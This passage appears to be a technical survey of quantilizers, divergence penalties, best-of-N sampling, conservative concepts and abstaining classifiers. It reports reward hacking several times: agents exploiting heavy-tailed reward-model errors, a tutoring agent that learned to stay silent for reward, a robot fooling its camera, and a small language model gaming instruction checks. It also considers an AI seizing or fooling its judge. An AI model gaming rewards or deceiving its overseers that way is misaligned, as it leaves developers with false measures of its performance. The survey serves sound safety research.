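Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail badly when the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the natural probability that the reward exceeds t is 1/t³. An agent can raise the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent, which adds at least 10 to its average reward for 0.2 bits of KL divergence. Raising the probability of a reward above a million from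 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ also adds at least 10, but with only about 0.0004 bits of KL divergence, even though the unnaturalness rises to 43 bits. By aiming for even more extreme rewards, the agent can achieve any average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the extreme rewards are errors in the reward model, the agent's true performance may be no better than the original model's.

A limit on unnaturalness blocks this strategy, since with 20 bits the reward above a million would have a probability of only about one in a trillion. But the limit doesn't ensure that optimization is useful. Kwa and colleagues also studied a quantilizer that picks at random among natural actions whose proxy reward is above a threshold. If the proxy's errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to that of the base distribution as the threshold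 rises, because nearly every action above a high threshold got there by error. If the errors are independent and have very light tails, the average true value instead grows without limit, provided true value has no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 sequences from the language model Llama 7B-chat with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. They also searched for sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The policy's unnaturalness would be roughly 1,900 bits. The KL penalty would therefore have been enough to discourage this exploit, although a stronger search might find better ones.

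If the reward has an upper limit, a KL penalty caps the ratio. With rewards between 0 and R and a penalty coefficient β, training ideally produces an f proportional to b(x) exp(U(x)/β), and no ratio exceeds exp(R/β). *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves a similar cap, whose exponent also grows with the length of the response, for a method that steers a model as it writes. Such caps can be too high to help. If R/β is 100, for example, the cap is about 144 bits.

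### Penalties that weigh large ratios more heavily

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence lies between the average log-ratio and the maximum ratio. It is the average of f(x)/b(x) under f, minus one. In the one-in-a-billion example it is about 100,000, so penalizing it would discourage what a KL penalty allows.

It also gives a better Goodhart guarantee. If the proxy's root-mean-square error under b is ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the loss under f to ε times the square root of the average ratio. A quantilizer's average ratio is at most 1/q, so its loss is at most ε/√q. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 instead of 1. This tighter bound requires a stronger assumption, because a limit on root-mean-square error restricts huge errors on rare actions more than the same limit on average error does.

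In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proved a bound of this kind for agents that act over many steps, and compared penalties in five simulated tasks. The penalties differed in which divergence they used and in whether it compared the agent's choice of action in each situation or how often the agent reached each situation and took each action there. Three of the tasks were controlling self-driving cars in traffic, giving insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and training a language model with a small reward model while a larger one served as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

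| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, situations and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | same as actions |
| χ², situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | same as actions |
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that came from optimizing the proxy alone. For insulin, the choice of divergence mattered little, but comparing situations as well as actions made a large difference, because small changes in dosing add up to very different glucose levels. In a fourth task, on pandemic restrictions, a KL penalty did best. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which developers could not measure in practice.

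The χ² divergence is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2, which belongs to the same family as Taylor's measure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) applies penalties from that family to the problem Kwa and colleagues studied. It proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on such a divergence also limits how far the expected reward can rise.

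A developer might instead penalize individual responses that the original model finds unlikely. This resembles the scheme Taylor rejected because it favored crystalline burritos, and an experiment in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) shows a similar failure. Training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy checkable instructions raised its instruction-following score from 22.22 to 41.44, but the quality of its responses fell from 3.98 to 2.16. Adding a bonus for likelihood made the responses very likely and more than three times as long, and quality fell further, to 1.91. Giving the bonus only to responses of moderate likelihood kept quality at 4.01, but the instruction-following score rose only to 28.78.

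### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is a common way to limit the ratio without a penalty. The system draws N responses from the original model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It can return a response x only if x is among the N draws, which has probability at most N times b(x). Best-of-N therefore has at most log₂(N) bits of unnaturalness, or 13 bits for N = 8,192.

A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same limit as best-of-N sampling, but its responses score higher on average, as Taylor's optimality proof implies. With N = 10, the best of ten draws beats an average of about 91 percent of natural responses, and a random draw from the top tenth beats an average of 95 percent.

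Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyzed the effect of increasing N. A larger N makes it more likely that a good response is among the draws, but also lets in more responses that the reward model overrates. Their upper bound on the loss from these errors grows as ε√N, where ε is again the root-mean-square error. This matches the quantilizer's ε/√q when q = 1/N. They also constructed cases in which the loss grows at about this rate, so extra computation eventually makes the results worse.

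Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the optimal distribution under a χ² penalty with coefficient β. Its largest ratio is about R/β, no matter how many responses it draws. If R/β is 100, that is less than 7 bits, compared with 144 bits under a KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with the alternative on the language model Phi-3-Mini, with N = 8,192. On grade-school math problems with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the original model, while the alternative raised it by 0.9 percent, which was within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the alternative by 12.4 percent. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, and the setup gave the alternative an advantage because the researchers tuned its β but kept N fixed.

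### Learning the base distribution

All of these limits are relative to b, which for a language model is itself a learned imitation of people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argued that an agent can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the people. They trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

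With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both sides had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the 20 nats. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, judged the original model's teaching better in 89 percent of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85 percent with the 10-nat agents.

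Limiting the maximum ratio instead might not have helped. An agent that drew only from Mixtral's own silent conversations would have the same KL divergence and unnaturalness, because the two measures agree when one distribution is another restricted to a set. A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that Mixtral produces once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. The problem is that Mixtral makes this simple behavior more likely than it is among people.

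They also proved a result about Solomonoff induction, the method by which Taylor's machine learns b. For every program that predicts a person's actions, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts the actions of a reward maximizer. If the addition takes 300 bits, the longer program starts with 2⁻³⁰⁰ of the shorter one's weight. Data gathered before the event can't reduce that share, because both programs predict it equally well. After the event, a maximizer has at most about 300 bits of unnaturalness, regardless of how much training data there was or how safely the person behaved. A strict limit of 20 bits would still exclude it. But bits add up over repeated choices, so an agent that uses one bit per action needs a budget of 300 bits to take 300 actions, which is about enough to allow the maximizer too.

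Cohen and colleagues proposed a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns it. If the true description of the person is among those hypotheses, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take an action, so a limit on the ratio relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person. The probabilities then usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent stops and asks for help. An earlier theorem shows that such an imitator asks less and less often, but the researchers knew of no practical way to compute it.

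## Conservative concepts and classifiers that abstain, 2015 to 2026

### A classifier that can ask for help

In a post of 2 October 2015, four days after the one on quantilizers, Taylor applied the same inequality to a system that judges things instead of making them. For each question, the system can either use a trained classifier's answer or abstain, for instance by asking a person. Taylor imagined a system that learns from people's judgments about ordinary moral problems and then has to decide whether to cover the universe with tiny smiley faces. Its good record on ordinary problems is no evidence that it would get this one right.

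Let p_train(x) be the probability of question x in the training data, and p_test(x) the system's prediction of how likely x is to come next. Using the classifier on x has an unknown cost c(x) of zero or more, which averages at most 1 over the training distribution. Abstaining always costs k. The system chooses π(x), the probability of using the classifier if x comes up, so its expected cost is

Σ p_test(x) [π(x) c(x) + (1 − π(x)) k]

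Taylor wanted the policy that does best in the worst case, over every cost function that averages at most 1 in training. Suppose we require the classifier's mistakes to cost at most d in expectation. As in the proof for quantilizers, the worst cost function puts everything on a single question x, with c(x) = 1/p_train(x), so the requirement caps π(x) at d·p_train(x)/p_test(x). Since abstaining is costly too, the system should use the classifier as often as this limit allows:

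π(x) = min(1, d·p_train(x)/p_test(x))

The worst-case total is then d + k Σ max(0, p_test(x) − d·p_train(x)), and the system picks the d that makes it smallest.

Suppose that 99 percent of the training questions were ordinary and 1 percent were odd, that the system assigns equal probability to the next question being either kind, and that the penalty for abstaining is 10.

| Policy | Ordinary questions answered | Odd questions answered | Worst-case expected cost |
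|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Answer only ordinary questions | 100% | 0% | 5.51 |
| Taylor's rule, d ≈ 0.505 | 100% | 1% | 5.45 |

Always answering can cause a harm of 50, because mistakes might cause a harm of 100 each on odd questions and none on ordinary ones, which still averages 1 in training. Under Taylor's rule, raising d, the possible harm, from zero is worthwhile at first because each extra 0.1 reduces abstention by 1 unit. Once d reaches 0.505, the system answers every ordinary question, and another 0.1 would reduce abstention by only 0.01.

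The rule still answers about one odd question in 99. This does not raise the worst-case cost, because ordinary questions already expose the system to a cost of 0.505, and a cost function that moved the harm to the odd questions could not exceed that. Taylor still found it somewhat worrying that the rule has some chance of answering any given question, and took this as a sign of a flaw in the approach.

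Comparing p_test with p_train has an advantage over rejecting whatever was improbable in training. Any particular photograph is extremely improbable, but the system can still judge it if it is about as improbable under p_test as under p_train. The comparison fails if every question carries its date, because no new question has a date from the training data and the system would abstain almost every time. This is the same harmless novelty problem as in the folded burrito example.

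The rule also needs accurate predictions of the coming questions. When there will be many of them, the expected number of times each will appear replaces p_test(x). This substitution assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harms from separate mistakes and that the system's answers do not influence later questions. Spammers violate the second assumption when they rewrite their messages after seeing which ones get through. Taylor suggested that the system might ask people about kinds of question it predicts it will receive but cannot yet judge.

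### Simple and narrow

The abstaining classifier leaves open what concept a system should learn from its examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took up this problem in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. The goal is to learn a concept that is simple but also admits as few things as possible. Shown five burritos and five objects that aren't burritos, a system should learn a rule that admits a sixth burrito and little else. A list of the five burritos' exact arrangements of atoms would be narrow but not simple, and would leave the system nothing new to make.

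A system that looks only for the simplest rule separating good examples from bad ones might learn from one poisoned example to avoid botulinum toxin but still use ricin. If developers added an example containing ricin, the system might still use radioactive iodine-131. Conservatism is meant to spare developers from adding a bad example for every poison.

An old proposal for aligning AI was to train it on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. A system with a simple concept of a smile might fill the world with molecule-sized smiley faces. With a conservative concept, it might accept only smiles on people who are feeling pleasure. This is closer to what the developers meant but still unsafe, because the system could produce such smiles by giving everyone heroin.

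Arbital also places the boundary around the causes of the system's sense data, such as the burrito itself, rather than around the images, because two burritos can look the same on camera when only one is poisonous. A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* described a robot that had learned from camera images to recognize a block in a slot. When it tried to put the block there itself, it held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked on camera to be inside. Giving the robot data on its joint positions fixed the problem, though a more capable system might find ways to fool the joint sensors too.

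Yudkowsky extended the idea from objects to plans. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, because that is how burritos are usually made, even if nanomachines could make an identical burrito. If it had watched game characters push boxes along the ground, it would make its own character walk too, even if the character could fly. Taylor's nanofactory does not distinguish between usual and unusual methods, because b covers burritos, not ways of making them. A quantilizer is closer to a conservative planner, since its base distribution covers actions.

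The planner could flag an unusual step for a person to check when the step has real advantages. Yudkowsky warned that a strong enough search might still find a dangerous case inside a conservative concept. To address this, he considered treating an object as exceptional if it were the only conservative instance with whatever special property the search was looking for, but he expected awkward problems of self-reference, because any planned event is special in that the system planned it.

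### Screwdrivers and ambiguous cases

By 2016 the problem was one of eight on a MIRI research agenda. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine a system that sees detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and then has to make a screwdriver. The developers want a fairly average one. The simplest concept of a screwdriver may include extremely tiny ones, which are cheaper to make. The narrowest concept covers only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. The system cannot copy any of them as precisely as they were scanned, so it would report that it is unable to make a screwdriver.

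They considered several existing methods:

- Training on adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a classifier, corrects the known errors but leaves others. People may also find it hard to label very strange objects.
- Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior. By default it would still learn a simple separation between good and bad cases, and maximizing the result would lead back to the edges.
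- In a generative adversarial network, one model makes objects while another tries to tell them from real examples. A critic may detect differences that the maker has no means of removing, such as a shade of paint that it does not have.
- An autoencoder compresses objects into a few important features, so the system could make objects that match the examples on those features alone. But the autoencoder may itself accept bizarre objects as good matches.

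Taylor's measure works well for the tiny screwdrivers. If one natural screwdriver in a million is tiny, a machine with a 10-bit limit makes at most about one tiny screwdriver in a thousand. The measure fails with the missing paint. If every screwdriver the machine can make has a shade to which b assigns almost no probability, the machine exceeds its limit and stops over a harmless difference. The measure gives a guarantee without needing a boundary, but it cannot pick out the features that matter, and it relies on the examples being complete descriptions of the objects. Taylor and colleagues were unsure what would count as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts form a natural kind, meaning a category with a real common basis.

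Jessica Taylor's "Learning a concept using only positive examples" suggests defining a concept as everything that is unambiguously positive. It illustrates this with a well-known parable in which a neural network seems to learn to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to measure brightness. A system that considered both explanations would confidently label a Soviet tank in sunshine, but would ask a person about one under clouds.

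"Knows What It Knows" learning turns this into a game. The learner keeps every hypothesis that has predicted well so far, answers when those hypotheses nearly agree, and otherwise asks. It loses if any answer is off by more than a set amount. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk published in February 2017, notes that a learner can win with high probability, without asking too often, if the possible hypotheses form a small finite set or a low-dimensional linear class. This requires one of the hypotheses to be true, but a learner small enough to build will rarely have an exact model of the world among them.

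The talk describes a weaker assumption that MIRI was studying. The system has a prior Q over possible ways of labeling the inputs. The true prior P may differ from Q, but P(f) is at most r times Q(f) for every labeling f. The expected cost of the system's policy under P is therefore at most r times its expected cost under Q. Early results suggested that a system could avoid catastrophes under this assumption in at least some settings.

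Conservative concepts were still only "an initial idea" in that talk. MIRI had hoped its next hires would work on the machine learning agenda. But in July 2017 it announced that its research priorities had shifted and that Taylor and LaVictoire, two of the agenda's four authors, had left.

### Would a learner find the concept by itself?

In March 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether conservative concepts needed separate work. He considered the problem hopeless if an AI system has only examples and must extend "burrito" to new objects in the way people intend. But he argued that a system can do better if its reward depends on a judge, a process that people can actually run and that would recognize a burrito given enough time. The system can then do well by making things that are definitely burritos, so ordinary training should lead it to the concept "definitely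 a burrito" if that concept is easy to learn.

Yudkowsky had expected cautious generalization from a few burritos to be much simpler than defining an ideal judge, which might have to consider every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He asked whether Christiano was assuming a rating machine that the AI system could not seize or fool with a poison unknown to its builders.

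Christiano replied that the key question was how powerful the judge had to be. He agreed that building an extremely powerful judge looked hard, but the task looked much less daunting if the judge only had to be modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. People could run the judge on 1 percent of burritos and give it 50 times the maker's computing resources, which would increase total computation by only half. Christiano thought it more likely that a modestly more powerful judge would be enough, but he was not certain. He called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach.

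Judging only one burrito in 100 gives the maker a reason to behave well, but a poisonous burrito would still go out unexamined 99 times in 100. In the language-model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, training against a weak judge alone made the model worse. However, that judge was fixed and took little compute to run, so the result is weak evidence about a judge with far more resources than the system it judges.

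In another exchange on Arbital, a commenter proposed a possible middle way, in which a system keeps a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and makes whatever is most likely to be one. The respondent imagined a case where the good examples are fresh and the bad ones stale. The system might make something far fresher than any real burrito, unless one of its hypotheses was that a burrito can be too fresh. With a rich enough set of hypotheses, the proposal amounts to choosing an unambiguous case, because an object that satisfies all of them has the highest possible probability. The respondent accepted that this might work, but suggested that building in conservatism directly could be easier for systems not far beyond human ability.

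According to another comment on Arbital, the difficulty of each of these problems for a learner is an empirical question. Yudkowsky feared that the answer would come too late, since a simple system might appear to learn a concept perfectly only because its test problems resembled its training problems. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

### Penalizing volume

Alex Turner tried to build the demand for a simple, narrow concept into training itself. *Ambiguity Detection*, posted on 1 March 2018, and its revised version, *Open-Category Classification*, start from the fact that an ordinary classifier for cats and dogs divides up the whole space of images, so it calls even random static a cat or a dog. Turner's classifier would label most of the space "unknown". Training would minimize

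L + λR + g(V)

where L is the prediction error, R measures the classifier's complexity, λ sets how much complexity counts, and V is the proportion of all possible inputs that get a known label. The function g turns V, which is usually minute, into a penalty of useful size. A comment on the post explains why the volume term has to be added: if it multiplied the error, a classifier could bring the product to zero by calling everything unknown.

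If the penalty g(V) is n log V for n examples, it is the size principle in another form, because the negative logarithm of the likelihood (1/|h|)ⁿ is n log |h|. The penalty therefore has the same bias toward crystalline burritos as uniform sampling.

Volume is also hard to measure. A 32-by-32-pixel color image can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different forms, and a random sample of them would contain nothing like a cat. For a decision tree, a program can count the inputs that reach each outcome without running any of them. For neural networks, Turner's favored method compresses images into fewer dimensions and searches for the outer surface of each known class. The interior matters little because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In 50 dimensions, the outer tenth of the radius holds 99.5 percent of the volume.

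This works only if the compression keeps unfamiliar images out of the regions that familiar classes occupy, and Taylor and colleagues had already doubted that autoencoders would do that. Turner proposed first comparing classifiers with and without the penalty on input spaces small enough to count every input.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter studied conservatism in action instead. Their *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that is reluctant to cause unprecedented events because it is pessimistic about them. Its reward approaches at least human level. Greater pessimism makes the agent more cautious, but it then needs more observations before it starts to act. Cohen was unsure how useful the agent would be at the level of pessimism that safety might require.

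### Generating new examples in the limit

Theorists have more recently studied the task of producing new valid examples from positive ones for its own sake. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan consider an infinite list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly chooses one, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string in K eventually appears. After each string, an algorithm must produce one it has not yet seen. They prove that some algorithm, for any such list and any choice of K, produces only strings in K after some finite time.

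The algorithm favors narrow candidates. After t examples, it keeps whichever of the first t languages contain every example so far. It then selects the last kept language that lies inside all the earlier kept ones, and produces a new string from it.

If a language listed before K lacks some string in K, the algorithm drops it when that string appears. After finitely many steps, every remaining language before K contains all of K, so K qualifies. The algorithm then chooses either K or a later language contained in K, so every string in the chosen language is valid.

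Suppose the list begins with the whole numbers, the odd numbers, the odd primes and the multiples of four, and the examples are 3, 5, 13 and 19. The algorithm chooses the odd primes and might produce 7, which is correct even if K is the odd numbers. If 9 then appears, it drops the odd primes and can choose the odd numbers instead. It never has to identify which language is K, a task that is impossible for many lists when the learner sees only positive examples.

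However, the algorithm may settle on a very sparse part of K. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas showed in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that for a large class of language models and most collections of languages, a generator cannot both avoid invalid strings and cover the whole language. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), however, Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei found an algorithm whose strings make up a positive fraction of K, measured as long-run density in a fixed ordering of K's strings.

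In a second 2025 paper, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, they proved that the best guaranteed fraction is one half. An adversary can hold any algorithm to about half by always revealing the earliest string that neither side has used. They also proved that if the adversary withholds part of K forever, and the revealed strings have density α in K, the algorithm can still achieve α/2. This case is closer to the burrito machine's situation, since examples from a restaurant that serves no fish will never include a fish burrito.

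These theorems guarantee only that the output eventually becomes valid, whereas Taylor wanted to limit harm from the first burrito onward. If K is at position one million on the list, the algorithm may produce invalid strings for a million steps, and it gets no signal when the errors have stopped. The theorems also don't distinguish typical members of K from strange ones, so if K is the set of all screwdrivers, a tiny one is as valid as any other. Taylor's bound applies to a single draw and does not require the true concept to be on a list, but it does not guarantee that any particular burrito is good.
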